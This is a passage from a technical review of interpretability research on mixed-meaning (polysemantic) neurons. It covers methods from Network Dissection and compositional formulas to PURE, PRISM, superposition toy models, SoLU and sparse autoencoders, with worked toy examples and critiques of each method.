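In the example above, 110 of the unit's 200 marked pixels fell on cats. Suppose the other 90 fell on cars, which cover 800 pixels. The IoU for "car" is 90/(200 + 800 − 90), or 0.099, almost the same as for "cat". Network Dissection reports only the higher score, so this mixed unit appears in the results as a cat detector.

The same happened with real units. On the project page, unit 759 in one layer of GoogLeNet is an "airplane" unit with an IoU of 0.144, well above the cut-off. But the paper notes that it responds to white ellipsoids as well as jets. Another unit responds to both horses and dogs. Bau and colleagues recognised that a unit could detect several concepts, but kept one label per unit because they wanted to compare whole layers. Their count of detectors is therefore a poor guide to how many units are mixed. The threshold also discards 99.5 percent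 of each unit's activations, including any weaker responses to other concepts.

### Net2Vec and combinations of filters

Where Network Dissection finds a concept for each filter, Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, looked for a combination of filters for each concept. Their program learns a weight wₖ for every filter k in a layer and assigns a pixel to the concept if

Σₖ wₖ 1(aₖ > Tₖ) > 0

Here aₖ is the filter's activation at that pixel and Tₖ is its threshold, set as in Network Dissection. The term 1(…) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights so that the chosen pixels match the labelled ones as closely as possible.

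In the toy layer, with thresholds between 0 and 1, the weights (1, −1) give a sum of 1 for a cat, 0 for a car and −1 for a dog, so the method isolates cats even though unit 1 mixes them with cars. It can't isolate cars, because any weights that give the car a positive sum also give the cat or the dog one. A second version, which detects whether a concept is anywhere in an image, uses average activations and adds a learned constant. With both weights at 1 and a constant of −1.5, only the car's total is positive.

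Fong and Vedaldi tested the pixel version on 682 concepts in AlexNet. The combination of filters did at least as well as the best single filter for 92 percent of concepts in the first layer and 76 percent in the fifth. This comparison favours combinations because they include each single filter as a special case. They could do worse only if training went wrong, which happened mostly for concepts with few examples or very small objects. The number of filters needed is a better indication of how concepts are spread out. In the fifth layer, performance peaked at 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

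They also counted how often one filter was the best for several concepts. In the first layer, about 15 percent of filters were the best for at least 20 concepts each. Some of this sharing was inevitable because there were 682 concepts and so few filters, an average of 10.7 concepts per filter. A filter that is the best for several concepts also doesn't always mix unrelated features. One filter in the fifth layer responded to sheep, horses and cows, and the researchers interpreted it as a detector of animal torsos.

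Fong and Vedaldi's results gave another reason not to rely on top images. In many photographs of dogs, even the best "dog" filter marked none of the dog, often because its activation never reached the threshold. They recommended showing examples from the whole range of scores instead of only the highest-scoring ones.

The weights for a concept form a direction, much like an atom in dictionary learning, but someone has to choose the concept and label examples of it first. Net2Vec can therefore find a "cat" direction only if Broden has labeled cats, and it can't discover concepts in a layer that Broden doesn't label.

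### Logical formulas for a unit

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) went back to single units but described each one with a logical formula instead of one label. In the example with 200 marked pixels, "cat OR car" covers 1,800 labelled pixels, including all the marked ones, so its IoU is 200/1,800, or 0.11, which is higher than for either label alone. Formulas can also use AND and NOT, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

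Mu and Andreas used beam search because there are too many formulas to try all of them. The program scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these with every other concept, using each of the operators, scores the results and again keeps the ten best. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a chosen length.

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" applied the method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise places. The mean IoU was 0.059 with one concept per unit, as in Network Dissection, and 0.099 with up to ten. One unit had the label "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula, with an IoU of 0.17, included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, so the unit apparently detects most kinds of sports ground.

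Mu and Andreas then read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and judged 40 of them, or 31 percent, to be mixed. The remaining 88 seemed to have a single meaning, but the words in 28 of their formulas had no obvious connection. One formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and the pictures showed that the unit responds to vertical rails, which had no label. A program that compared only the words would probably have called this unit mixed.

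They also linked the formulas to the network's errors. One unit that supports the answer "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". The three other networks they tried did not make this mistake, so it came from how this network had combined the concepts. Another unit supports "swimming hole" and responds to water that isn't blue. Colouring the water blue changed the answer to "grotto" in several networks, which suggests a bias in their shared training photographs.

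How a unit's IoU related to accuracy depended on the network. In ResNet-18, accuracy on the images that activated a unit tended to rise with the unit's IoU (a correlation of 0.31). Mu and Andreas also studied a language network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In that network, accuracy tended to fall as IoU rose (a correlation of −0.60). The units that formulas described well mostly followed crude rules, such as treating "nobody" in the second sentence as a sign of contradiction. Adding "Nobody but" to the start of "The ladies are cooking" made the network wrongly predict a contradiction.

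### A formula for each range of activation

Mu and Andreas's image formulas describe only the top 0.5 percent of a unit's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extended the method to the rest. They sorted each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges with k-means and searched for a formula of up to three concepts for each range. This resembles the banding of the 1990s, except that an algorithm, not a person, chose the bands. They used five ranges because adding more mostly repeated the same formulas. A faster search reduced the time to find one formula from about an hour to less than two minutes.

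The table shows their results for the last layer of ResNet-18. A "default" formula is one like "Black OR Blue OR Grey", which also turned up for all the ranges in untrained networks.

| Range of activation | Mean IoU | Units with a default formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93 percent |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37 percent |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1 percent |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0 percent |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0 percent |

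The highest-scoring formulas are therefore the least meaningful, because large areas overlap by chance. If a range covers half of all pixels and a formula covers an unrelated half, they share a quarter of the pixels and together cover three quarters, which gives an IoU of 0.33. La Rosa and colleagues could recognise the default formulas only because they had also run the method on untrained networks, a control that IoU does not include.

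They found the same default formulas near zero in DenseNet-161, at a layer without a ReLU, where activations can be negative. In the middle range, 95 percent of units had default formulas, compared with only 5 percent in each of the most negative and most positive ranges. This fits the earlier observation that a neuron's negative activations can have a meaning of their own.

Some units had a consistent meaning that became more specific as activation rose, such as one that responds to streets in increasingly particular settings. Others responded to unrelated things at different activation levels, such as one with separate ranges for windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and counted a unit as unmixed only if the formulas for all five ranges were related. They judged about 85 percent to be mixed, though they warn that this judgement is subjective.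 Even so, the gap between 31 and 85 percent shows how much the number of mixed units depends on which activations one counts.

### The same unit in different texts

The choice of data can matter just as much. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT's final layer represents a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron.

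They first looked at the questions from Quora that activated neuron 221 most, which asked about the meanings of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of these sources would have had a clear but probably wrong idea of what the neuron does.

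The researchers tested how common this was with four sets of text. Two people looked at groups of ten sentences without knowing whether each group was chosen at random or was the top ten for a neuron or random direction. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the groups for neurons, 82 percent for random directions and 14 percent for randomly chosen sentences. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four sets.

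The patterns found for neuron 221 are poor evidence that it detects anything in particular, because random directions gave patterns just as often. This also weakens the case for calling it a mixed unit with a different facet revealed by each set of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each set of text occupies its own region of the space. The sentences farthest out in any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to resemble one another, whether or not the direction has a meaning. Some of the study's annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others.

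They did find signs of directions with a stable meaning. For each neuron, they divided each set of sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single set, this happened for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. It happened in all four sets for only 1.9 percent of pairs, still far more than chance would produce.

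This is close to Szegedy and colleagues' result, and it doesn't contradict the rotation test. Bolukbasi and colleagues used top examples rather than a score over a whole labelled collection. They also studied a different kind of unit. AlexNet applies a ReLU to each neuron separately, but BERT doesn't do this to the numbers in its output vector, so there is less reason to expect meanings to line up with those numbers.

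### Missing concepts, long formulas and cause

Methods that use labelled images all depend on their list of concepts. If a unit's real concept is missing from the list, the unit gets a low score or a strange formula, as with the vertical rails. *CoSy* (2024) notes that Network Dissection and Compositional Explanations also need images with labelled regions and mainly suit convolutional units. Longer lists become practical when a second network marks the concepts. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) aims to do without a fixed list.

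Another problem is that, with enough concepts to choose from, a long formula can fit almost any pattern of activation. The best score can't fall as the maximum length rises, because all the shorter formulas remain available. Suppose a formula has an intersection of I pixels and a union of U. Adding "OR" and a concept that doesn't overlap with the formula brings in i new marked pixels and e unmarked ones. The new IoU is (I + i)/(U + e), which is higher than I/U whenever i/e is greater than I/U. At an IoU of 0.059, the added concept needs only one marked pixel for every 17 unmarked ones to raise the score. That is still about 12 times the rate for an unrelated concept, so the extra terms usually reflect something about the unit, but perhaps not much.

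Beam search can also miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, introduced a search that always finds it, within the usual restrictions on how formulas combine concepts. They found that when concepts overlapped, 10 to 40 percent of the formulas from beam search were not the best.

Even a correct formula doesn't separate a mixture. If a unit's formula is "cat OR car" and its activation is 3, we can't tell from the formula and activation which of the two is present. We would need the picture or the activations of other units, which the network's next layer also uses. The formula also doesn't determine whether its parts belong together. People had to decide that in both studies of 128 units.

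A unit's overlap with a concept does not prove that the network uses the unit for that concept. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* by removing units from a place classifier, which they did by setting the units' outputs to zero. They ranked the 512 units in one layer by how much accuracy on "ski resort" fell when each was removed. The top four had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. The intact network distinguished ski resorts from other places with 81.4 percent accuracy. Removing these four units reduced that to 64.0 percent, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent.

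When they removed those 20 units, accuracy over all 365 kinds of place fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 percent. Losing one class barely changes overall accuracy, which may explain an older finding, described in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), that removing units selective for one class lowers overall accuracy no more than removing other units does.

The ski resort test started with the units that mattered and then looked up their labels, while a test on a network that generates pictures of churches started with the labels. The researchers removed 20 units associated with trees, and more than half of the tree pixels disappeared while other objects stayed intact. The label therefore predicted the effect for these units. But switching off a mixed unit removes all its roles at once, so neither test can measure what each role contributes.

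## 2020 to 2025: splitting one neuron by its examples or its circuits

A formula such as "cat OR car" lists what excites a neuron but doesn't show whether the network handles cats and cars separately. From 2020, some researchers studied circuits to find out. A circuit is a set of features in successive layers and the weights that connect them. Other researchers continued to work with the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, and looked for better ways to sort them.

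### A car feature among dog detectors

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues argued that people can read meaningful algorithms directly from a network's weights. For instance, a middle layer of InceptionV1 has a car detector that responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. They were surprised to find that the next layer spreads the car feature across several neurons, most of which seem to be mainly dog detectors, instead of having an equally clean car detector.

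They concluded that this mixing was no accident, because the network already had a pure car neuron and then combined its signal with others. They attributed the mixing to superposition, an explanation that co-author Cammarata later rejected. They hoped that researchers could one day "unfold" a network into one with only pure neurons, or train networks without mixed neurons.

Another of their circuits suggests that facets with different causes can still share a meaning. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in two separate pathways, which inhibit each other over three layers. Some neurons in later layers respond to both. Such a neuron has two facets with different causes, but most people would say it has one meaning, "dog head".

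### Facets in CLIP

Goh and colleagues classified a random sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image side. They could interpret 76 percent of the neurons. Another 18 percent were mixed but had facets they could interpret, and they could not interpret the remaining 6 percent. Because the sample was so small, the share of interpretable neurons in the whole layer could be anywhere from 64 to 88 percent.

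Some of the mixed neurons had meanings that seemed to be linked. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. These words share a few letters, so they overlap in the facet that responds to written words, but the neuron also responds to other things associated with each. Goh and colleagues called such neurons "conjoined", though they hadn't ruled out coincidence. If the links are real, each of these neurons has several related meanings.

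They also found a way to picture one facet at a time. They chose a theme, such as faces, text or architecture, and trained a simple classifier to recognise it from the activations of a lower layer. Then they optimised an image to maximise

a(x) + w · (g(x) ⊙ ∇a)

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation, g(x) is the vector of lower-layer activations, and w is the vector of the classifier's weights. The vector ∇a gives the rate at which the neuron's activation rises with each lower activation, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The expression in brackets therefore gives each lower unit's contribution to the neuron.

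A simpler formula, with w · g(x) as the second term, gave much worse pictures. Goh and colleagues believe that ∇a filters out lower-layer activity that has no effect on the neuron. The method can't discover facets because a person has to choose the themes.

### Concept vectors

In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) instead found a neuron's facets by clustering. They studied a layer of 2,048 channels near the end of InceptionV3, a later relative of InceptionV1, using 130 images from each class of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their method has five steps.

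1. Average each channel's activation over all positions, which gives one vector of 2,048 numbers per photograph.
2. Take the 100 photographs that activate the chosen neuron most.
3. Apply hierarchical clustering to their vectors, stopping when the closest groups are further apart than a chosen distance.
4. Run k-means with the resulting number of clusters. Remove outliers, then drop any cluster with fewer than five photographs.
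5. Average the vectors in each remaining cluster and scale the result to length one.

Each result is a "concept vector", a direction in the activation space of the whole layer. The method found two vectors for neuron 5, which responds most to peacocks and vans, and only one for neuron 13, which responds to images with dark backgrounds.

The distance threshold in step 3 determines how many meanings a neuron is given. Neuron 1 responds to underwater scenes. With a threshold between about 14 and 17, its photographs form two clusters, one of scuba divers and one of general scenes such as coral. Above 17, they form a single cluster. Neuron 35 responds to apples and to sports, and these clusters stay separate up to a threshold of about 28. A threshold of 20 would give neuron 1 one meaning and neuron 35 two, which is probably how most people would count them. O'Mahony and colleagues used 15, which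 splits both. They regard the adjustable threshold as an advantage because users can choose how finely to divide concepts, but it also means that the method can't by itself distinguish facets of one meaning from separate meanings.

To test the vectors, they showed eight people the photographs that scored highest along each one. The participants spotted every image that came from a different vector and agreed with proposed labels 97 percent of the time. The vectors seem to pick out coherent sets of photographs. It is less certain that they account for the neuron, because the two vectors for neuron 35 came from only 52 of its top 100 photographs. The method had discarded the rest, including three with a net-like pattern that formed a separate cluster.

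### Sorting by cause with PURE

The activations of a whole layer reflect everything in a photograph, including things that have no effect on a given neuron. Suppose a neuron responds to cats and cars, and its layer also contains a sky unit and a car unit. In the layer below, units for fur, metal and blue connect to the neuron with weights of 2, 2 and 0.

| Picture | Activations in the layer (neuron, sky, car) | Contributions to the neuron (fur, metal, blue) |
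|---|---|---|
| Cat indoors | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Cat outdoors | (2, 3, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Car in a garage | (2, 0, 1) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Car outdoors | (2, 3, 1) | (0, 2, 0) |

Clustering the activations into two groups with k-means separates indoor from outdoor pictures, because the sky unit varies by 3 and the car unit by only 1. Clustering the contributions instead separates cats from cars perfectly. The blue unit is active outdoors, but its weight is zero, so it contributes nothing.

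Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, used this idea to split neurons in three ResNet image classifiers. For each of a neuron's 100 strongest images, they calculated how much each unit i in the layer below contributed to neuron k:

Rᵢ = aᵢ × ∂aₖ/∂aᵢ

The second factor is how fast the neuron's activation rises with the lower unit's activation. If only one layer of weights separates them, this rate is the weight between them. Computing it takes a partial backward pass, which traces effects from the neuron back only as far as the layer below. K-means then sorts the 100 vectors of contributions, usually into two clusters. The centre of each cluster defines a "virtual neuron" without changing the network, and a new image belongs to the virtual neuron with the nearest centre.

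In ResNet-50, this separated orcas from printed letters in one neuron, and badgers from the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs in another. But a neuron with three apparent meanings did not separate well into two clusters.

Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP to measure the quality of the splits. They cropped each image to the part responsible for the neuron's activation and converted the crops into CLIP vectors. In a good split, vectors from the same cluster should be close together and vectors from different clusters far apart. Clusters based on contributions did better than clusters based on activations in all three networks, with two, three, four or five clusters. The contribution-based clusters were nearly as good as clusters made directly from the crops with DINOv2, a separate vision model.

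Distances between contributions also matched CLIP's distances more closely than distances between activations did. For example, one neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon, but its photographs also contain aeroplanes or boats. These objects make the activations look very different even though the neuron responds to the same feature each time. The sky in the table above causes the same problem.

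The comparison tested clustering by contributions against clustering by activations, but it did not test O'Mahony and colleagues' full procedure, which uses a threshold and discards outliers. Both methods instead sorted all 100 images into a fixed number of clusters. The researchers also chose the crops with a technique closely related to the one that computes the contributions, which may have favoured PURE.

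CLIP is not an ideal way to judge splits either. Another neuron seems to respond to triangular shapes in toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP puts the dogs and the windmills in different groups, although the neuron apparently responds to both for the same reason. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether a good split should follow visual differences or differences that matter to the network. If it should follow what matters to the network, CLIP can give a high score to the wrong split.

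### Rewiring the network

A virtual neuron is a label for an image, so researchers can't switch it off or make a picture that activates it in the usual way. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, changed the network's connections instead. They looked for channels that matter to at least two classes and, for each class, averaged the contributions from the layer below. They treated a channel as mixed if the two averages had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Channel 1660 of ResNet-50, which responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, had a similarity of 0.47.

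They then replaced the mixed channel with three new ones. The first drops the connections mainly important for cauliflowers, and the second drops those mainly important for clocks. Both keep the shared connections, which are not mainly important for either class. The third contains only the shared connections, and the network subtracts it so that they are not counted twice. If the clock connections supply an input of 3, the cauliflower connections 2 and the shared ones 1, the three channels have inputs of 4, 3 and 1, and 4 + 3 − 1 = 6, the original total.

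Across all the mixed channels found in one layer, the first new channel reached 114 percent of the original activation on images of its own class and −9 percent on images of the other class. For the second channel, the figures were 125 and −21 percent. The method needs class labels and handles only two concepts at a time. It would miss a channel that mixes two things found in the same class.

In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) removed the need for labels. They cluster the contributions for a neuron's strongest responses, as in PURE, but with an algorithm that infers the number of clusters from how densely the points are packed. Then they divide the neuron's incoming weights among new subunits, one per cluster. Each weight goes to the clusters in which it is clearly most important, or is split equally among all of them if it isn't clearly more important in some than in others.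 The shares of each weight add up to the original weight, so the subunits' activations add up to the original neuron's (before any ReLU). Researchers can then strengthen or weaken one subunit without changing the others.

### A score for mixing and several descriptions per neuron

Another group of methods uses a second model to sort a neuron's examples. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, proposed a single score for how mixed a neuron is. They take the 50 image patches that activate the neuron most, convert them into CLIP vectors and divide these into two to five clusters. The score combines how well separated the clusters are, how closely they match the images' class labels, and how much higher CLIP scores the best text label for each cluster than the next best.

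The researchers compare each of the three measurements with values from randomised data and convert it to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is chance level. Earlier work rarely used this kind of control. The index is the product of the three numbers, so its chance level is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. In the last block of ResNet-50, a randomly chosen real neuron scored higher than a randomised one 98.7 percent of the time.

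However, the control for the first measurement can't work as described. Gupta and Kumar produce random data by rotating the CLIP vectors, which preserves all the distances between them. The clusters in the rotated data are therefore as well separated as in the original, apart from small differences between k-means runs. The first measurement should stay near 0.5 for every neuron, yet they report that it perfectly separates real neurons from randomised ones.

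They also tested the clusters by changing images for ten neurons with high scores, replacing the patch that most excited each neuron. Activation rose when the new patch came from the same cluster and fell when it came from the neuron's other cluster. They take this as evidence that the clusters are real. But both clusters come from the neuron's 50 strongest patches, so a neuron that responds to either cats or cars should stay active when a car replaces a cat. The drop in activation is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that these neurons are mixed.

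The ranking of neurons is unstable too. Scores based on 40 patches had a correlation of only about 0.42 with scores based on 50.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) applies a similar approach to language models. PRISM samples 1,000 texts from the top 1 percent of a neuron's activations and sorts them into five clusters by meaning, as measured by a separate language model. For each cluster, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes a description from the 20 texts that activate the neuron most strongly, with the most activating words marked.

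To test a description, the researchers generated new texts that fit it and compared how strongly the neuron activated on these and on ordinary texts. The score is the probability that a fitting text activates the neuron more than an ordinary one does, so 0.5 is chance. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, the best of a neuron's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average. An earlier method that produces only one description per neuron scored 0.64.

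Part of this lead comes from taking the best of five descriptions. When the researchers gave neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, so the gap between 0.65 and 0.85 is a better measure of what PRISM adds. PRISM's own five descriptions also averaged 0.65, about the same as the earlier method's single description, so many neurons had at least one good description but not five.

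OpenAI had labelled neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM's descriptions of it include numbers and time periods, personal experiences, and the articles "a" and "an" before nouns. These may be separate meanings, but numbers and articles do similar jobs before a noun, and PRISM groups texts by topic rather than by what made the neuron respond. A neuron that responds to a single common word could therefore get five clusters on five topics. The marked words may help the describing model identify what the clusters share, and for one neuron almost all of its descriptions included units of time. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a related method that splits the texts into shorter segments before clustering them.

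### Strong responses, single causes and single neurons

Most of these methods use only a very small share of a neuron's responses. O'Mahony and colleagues used 100 photographs out of about 130,000. Goh and colleagues had already warned against looking only at the strongest responses, and they labelled about 650 images from across one CLIP neuron's activation range. Among the images that activated it most strongly, more than 90 percent were related to Donald Trump. Images of people associated with Trump, such as Mike Pence, produced weaker activations, and images of Martin Luther King produced negative ones. La Rosa and colleagues' formulas for different activation ranges also suggest that a neuron's weaker responses can have unrelated meanings. PURE still assigns a weak response to one of its virtual neurons, because it always chooses the nearest cluster centre, however far away that is.

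K-means also puts each response in a single cluster, even when the response has more than one cause. In the table above, a picture of a cat sitting on a car would give contributions of (2, 2, 0). This is 2 away from both the cat cluster at (2, 0, 0) and the car cluster at (0, 2, 0), so PURE would have to pick one arbitrarily. Rewired subunits handle this case better. A cat subunit with only the fur connection and a car subunit with only the metal connection would each output 2, so the picture would count as both.

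Sorting by cause can fail in two other ways. It could split a neuron that has only one meaning, such as the dog-head neurons in InceptionV1, which receive input from separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads. It can also fail to separate two meanings if a unit in the layer below is already mixed. If one lower unit responds to both fur and metal, cats and cars make identical contributions and no clustering can separate them. Dreyer and colleagues suggest using whole circuits instead of one layer, which might help with this second problem. Tigges and colleagues' later method also uses the neurons downstream.

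Splitting one neuron at a time is a poor way to find features that many neurons share. If PURE split the dog neurons that carry the car feature, it might find a "car" virtual neuron in each, but it has no step to identify them as parts of one feature. Concept vectors describe the whole layer, so researchers could at least check whether vectors from different neurons point in the same direction.

A feature may also be too weak in each neuron to show up in that neuron's top examples. Suppose it adds 0.3 to each of 20 neurons, and each neuron's top 100 images all produce activations above 5. The feature will probably not stand out in any of those lists, yet a unit in the next layer that adds up the 20 neurons with weights of 1 receives 6 from it. OpenAI may have come across such a case in CLIP. The model could often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which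 neighbourhood, but the researchers searched for a San Francisco neuron and could not find one.

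## 2022 to 2024: sparse autoencoders become the standard method

A feature that many neurons share weakly is hard to find by splitting neurons one at a time. Arora and colleagues had avoided this problem with word vectors by looking for atoms shared across a collection of vectors. In 2021 researchers applied the same idea to a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and by 2024 a fast version had become the usual way to deal with mixed units.

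### Dictionary learning on BERT

Instead of using one fixed vector per word, a transformer computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word and revises it from layer to layer. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, collected these vectors from all the layers of a 12-layer BERT and learned a single dictionary for them. They wrote each vector as

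x = Φα + ε

where the columns of Φ are the atoms, α contains the weights, and ε is a small error. The weights can't be negative, and most are zero. An iterative algorithm finds them for each vector. One dictionary can serve every layer because each layer adds to what earlier layers produced, so a feature that forms early should still be present later.

One atom came to represent the verb "left", as in "he left his family". In the vectors that enter the first layer, it responded to "left" in any sense, including "left wing" and "left hand". By layer 4, its weight alone distinguished the verb from the other uses with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5 percent, compared with 96.3 percent for a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. This test covered only one word. Other atoms responded to longer patterns, such as a series of adjectives or a conversion like "56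 inches (140 cm)".

Yun and colleagues presented the dictionary as a visualisation tool and did not set out to explain mixed neurons. They say that such a dictionary typically has more atoms than the vectors have dimensions, but Bricken and colleagues describe the one Yun's team used as having fewer.

### The toy model and its three remedies

*Toy Models of Superposition* gave researchers a reason to look for more atoms than neurons. The small networks in which Elhage and colleagues observed superposition compress n features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then recover them:

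h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the strength of each feature, which is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The columns of W are the features' directions, and b is a set of learned constants. Training reduces the squared error between x and x′, with more weight on the important features. Since the researchers defined the features, they could check which ones the network kept.

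In the simplest case, two features share one number, h. Suppose their directions are 1 and −1, and b is zero. If only the first feature is present, with strength 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the two outputs before the ReLU are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU turns the second into 0, so the output is exactly right. If both features have strength 0.8, they cancel and the network loses both. Sharing the number therefore helps only if the features seldom occur together. Without the ReLU, the −0.8 would remain as an error, and a purely linear network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

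As features became sparser, the best arrangement changed abruptly from ignoring the extra feature to storing it in superposition, sharing a dimension. Networks could also compute with features stored this way. One with 40 neurons learned to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Its neurons were all clean when the features were dense and all mixed when they were very sparse. At intermediate sparsity, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for several others. Such a neuron's strongest activations look clean but its weaker ones look mixed, so its top examples are misleading.

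Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of a network's features because it would help rule out dangerous behaviour, such as deliberate deception. They saw three ways to get such a list.

1. Train a network that has no superposition. A penalty on activations achieved this in the toy model, but it made the network less accurate, and they expected a large loss of performance in real models.
2. Train the network as usual, then use sparse coding to find more directions than it has neurons. This does no harm to the network, but nobody knows how many directions to look for. For a large language model, it would mean factorising a table of millions of neurons by billions of examples.
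3. Combine the two, by training a network with less superposition and then finding the remaining directions.

Most of the older methods divided one neuron's responses into groups. If a feature is a direction across many neurons, the meanings found in one neuron show only a fragment of each feature. Researchers who accepted superposition as the main cause of mixing therefore ruled out these methods before anyone had compared them with the new ones.

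### Training the mixing away

The same group had already tried the first remedy. Three months earlier, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, had replaced the usual activation function in language models with one called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax converts a layer's numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, giving the largest numbers most of the total. Multiplying each number by its share leaves a feature that uses one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), almost unchanged, but shrinks a feature spread over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This should encourage the network to give each feature its own neuron.

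The researchers compared SoLU models of five sizes with ordinary ones, using 60 neurons from each. Evaluators spent a minute or two on each neuron without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as readable if one rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of readable neurons from about 35 to 60 percent. In the largest, 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33 to 42 percent.

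SoLU alone made a model perform like one 30 to 50 percent smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a layer's numbers and rescales them to a standard spread. But LayerNorm also reverses SoLU's shrinking of features spread over several neurons. For example, SoLU reduces a feature spread over two neurons from (1, 1, 0, 0) to about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), and LayerNorm turns this into (1, 1, −1, −1). A feature that started as (4, 4, 0, 0) would end up with the same values. The researchers suspected that superposition remained in small activations, which later layers could still use.

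One of the researchers checked this on a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", by sorting about a thousand examples from before and after LayerNorm. Weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after LayerNorm. The check was informal and not blinded. The researchers later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their measure of readability, because clean responses at strong activations are little evidence of clean responses at weaker ones. SoLU may therefore have made neurons cleaner only at strong activations and left their weaker activations mixed.

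Bricken and colleagues tried an extreme form of the first remedy by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This makes superposition impossible, but the neurons were still mixed, as in their example of the single on-off neuron. They abandoned this approach and looked for directions in ordinary networks instead.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Iterative dictionary learning solves a new search problem for each activation vector. A sparse autoencoder instead learns to estimate the weights in one step. In Bricken and colleagues' version, the encoder computes

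f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

and the decoder rebuilds the activation vector:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The vector f contains one weight for each atom, the columns of W_d are the atoms, and bₑ and b_d are learned constants. Training adjusts all of these to reduce the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

over a large number of activation vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, whose strength the researchers set with λ. Every atom has length one. Otherwise the autoencoder could evade the penalty by making the atoms ten times longer and the weights ten times smaller.

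In the toy layer, a cat gives (1, 0), a dog (0, 1) and a car (1, 1). An encoder can compute the cat weight as ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the dog weight as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and the car weight as ReLU(1.41(x₁ + x₂ − 1)).

| Picture | Activations | Cat, car and dog weights | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| Car | (1, 1) | 0, 1.41, 0 | (1, 1) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | 0, 0, 1 | (0, 1) |
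| Cat on a car | (2, 1) | 1, 2.83, 0 | (3, 2) |

The encoder separates the three single objects perfectly. For the cat on the car, it picks the right two atoms, which k-means could not do, but gives the car atom twice the correct weight. No encoder of this form gets that weight right in all four cases, although a search over possible weights would.

Bricken and colleagues chose the autoencoder partly because it is a weak algorithm. It works in a single step, as the network's own layers do, whereas a stronger method might recover features that the network itself can't access. An autoencoder can also learn from far more data. The team had tried several classic dictionary learning methods and had problems with overfitting, but they based their choice on these general reasons, not on a comparison of scores.

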